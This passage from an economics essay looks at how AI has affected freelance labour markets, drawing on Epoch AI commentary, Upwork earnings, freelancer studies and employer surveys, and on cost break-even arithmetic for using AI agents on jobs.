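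Anson Ho of Epoch AI draws nearly the opposite lesson from benchmarks. In February 2026, he noted that models had already matched professionals on GDPval, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. One reason is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Another is that when AI takes over part of a job, a different part becomes the hard one. For example, Epoch's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, they would still have to understand the answers and follow up on them during the conversation. Ho still expects AI to take over his job eventually, but he thinks forecasts based on a list of tasks will usually predict automation too early.

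### What has happened to freelancers

Freelance work should show the effects of AI first if its tasks are the easiest to separate from a job. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reviews research that found demand for freelancers has fallen since tools such as ChatGPT became widely available, most sharply in coding, content writing and image generation. Freelancers in the more exposed occupations lost both contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest. The index would have been a poor warning of this, partly because it leaves out content writing.

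Upwork's accounts show a smaller effect overall. StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that revenue fell 1.7% from a year earlier, to $191.7 million. Management blamed a loss of clients on the automation of simpler work and on changes in Google Search, which had been bringing in customers. For the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $186 million and $914 million in total spending through its platform, and described a continuing shift towards larger clients and more complex work. That shift is consistent with AI taking over the simple jobs, but Upwork also has an incentive to describe its business this way to investors.

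OpenAI and Upwork's joint study found no simple pattern of substitution. Some of the activities that gained share on Upwork are common in ChatGPT, and others are not. But we can't tell from shares whether the whole market is shrinking. The study also found that AI-related postings had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month. This may only be because clients with bigger projects are more likely to ask for AI skills. Both companies also benefit from the impression that AI creates work for freelancers.

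Pay may fall even where the number of jobs doesn't. Most of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that once clients have the same tools, prices fall because the work takes less time. Lower prices also make it harder for an agent to compete. If a freelancer with AI charges $120 for what used to be a $200 job, the agent's run and the review together must cost less than about $50 instead of $83.

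Employers expected AI to have little effect on staff numbers in 2026. In a November 2025 survey for S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), the share of firms that expected AI to reduce employment was 2 percentage points larger than the share that expected it to increase employment. The share that expected AI to raise productivity was 59 points larger than the share that expected it to lower productivity.

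None of this evidence covers Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%, because Upwork's latest figures end in September and Anthropic released the model in November. The best score before that was Fable 5's 15.8%. At that success rate, trying an agent first on a $200 job saves money only if running it and reviewing its work cost less than about $32 in total, so most clients had little reason to give whole projects to the best agents. The small overall effect up to September is about what we would expect from this calculation, and it is weak evidence about what clients will do with an agent that succeeds more than twice as often.
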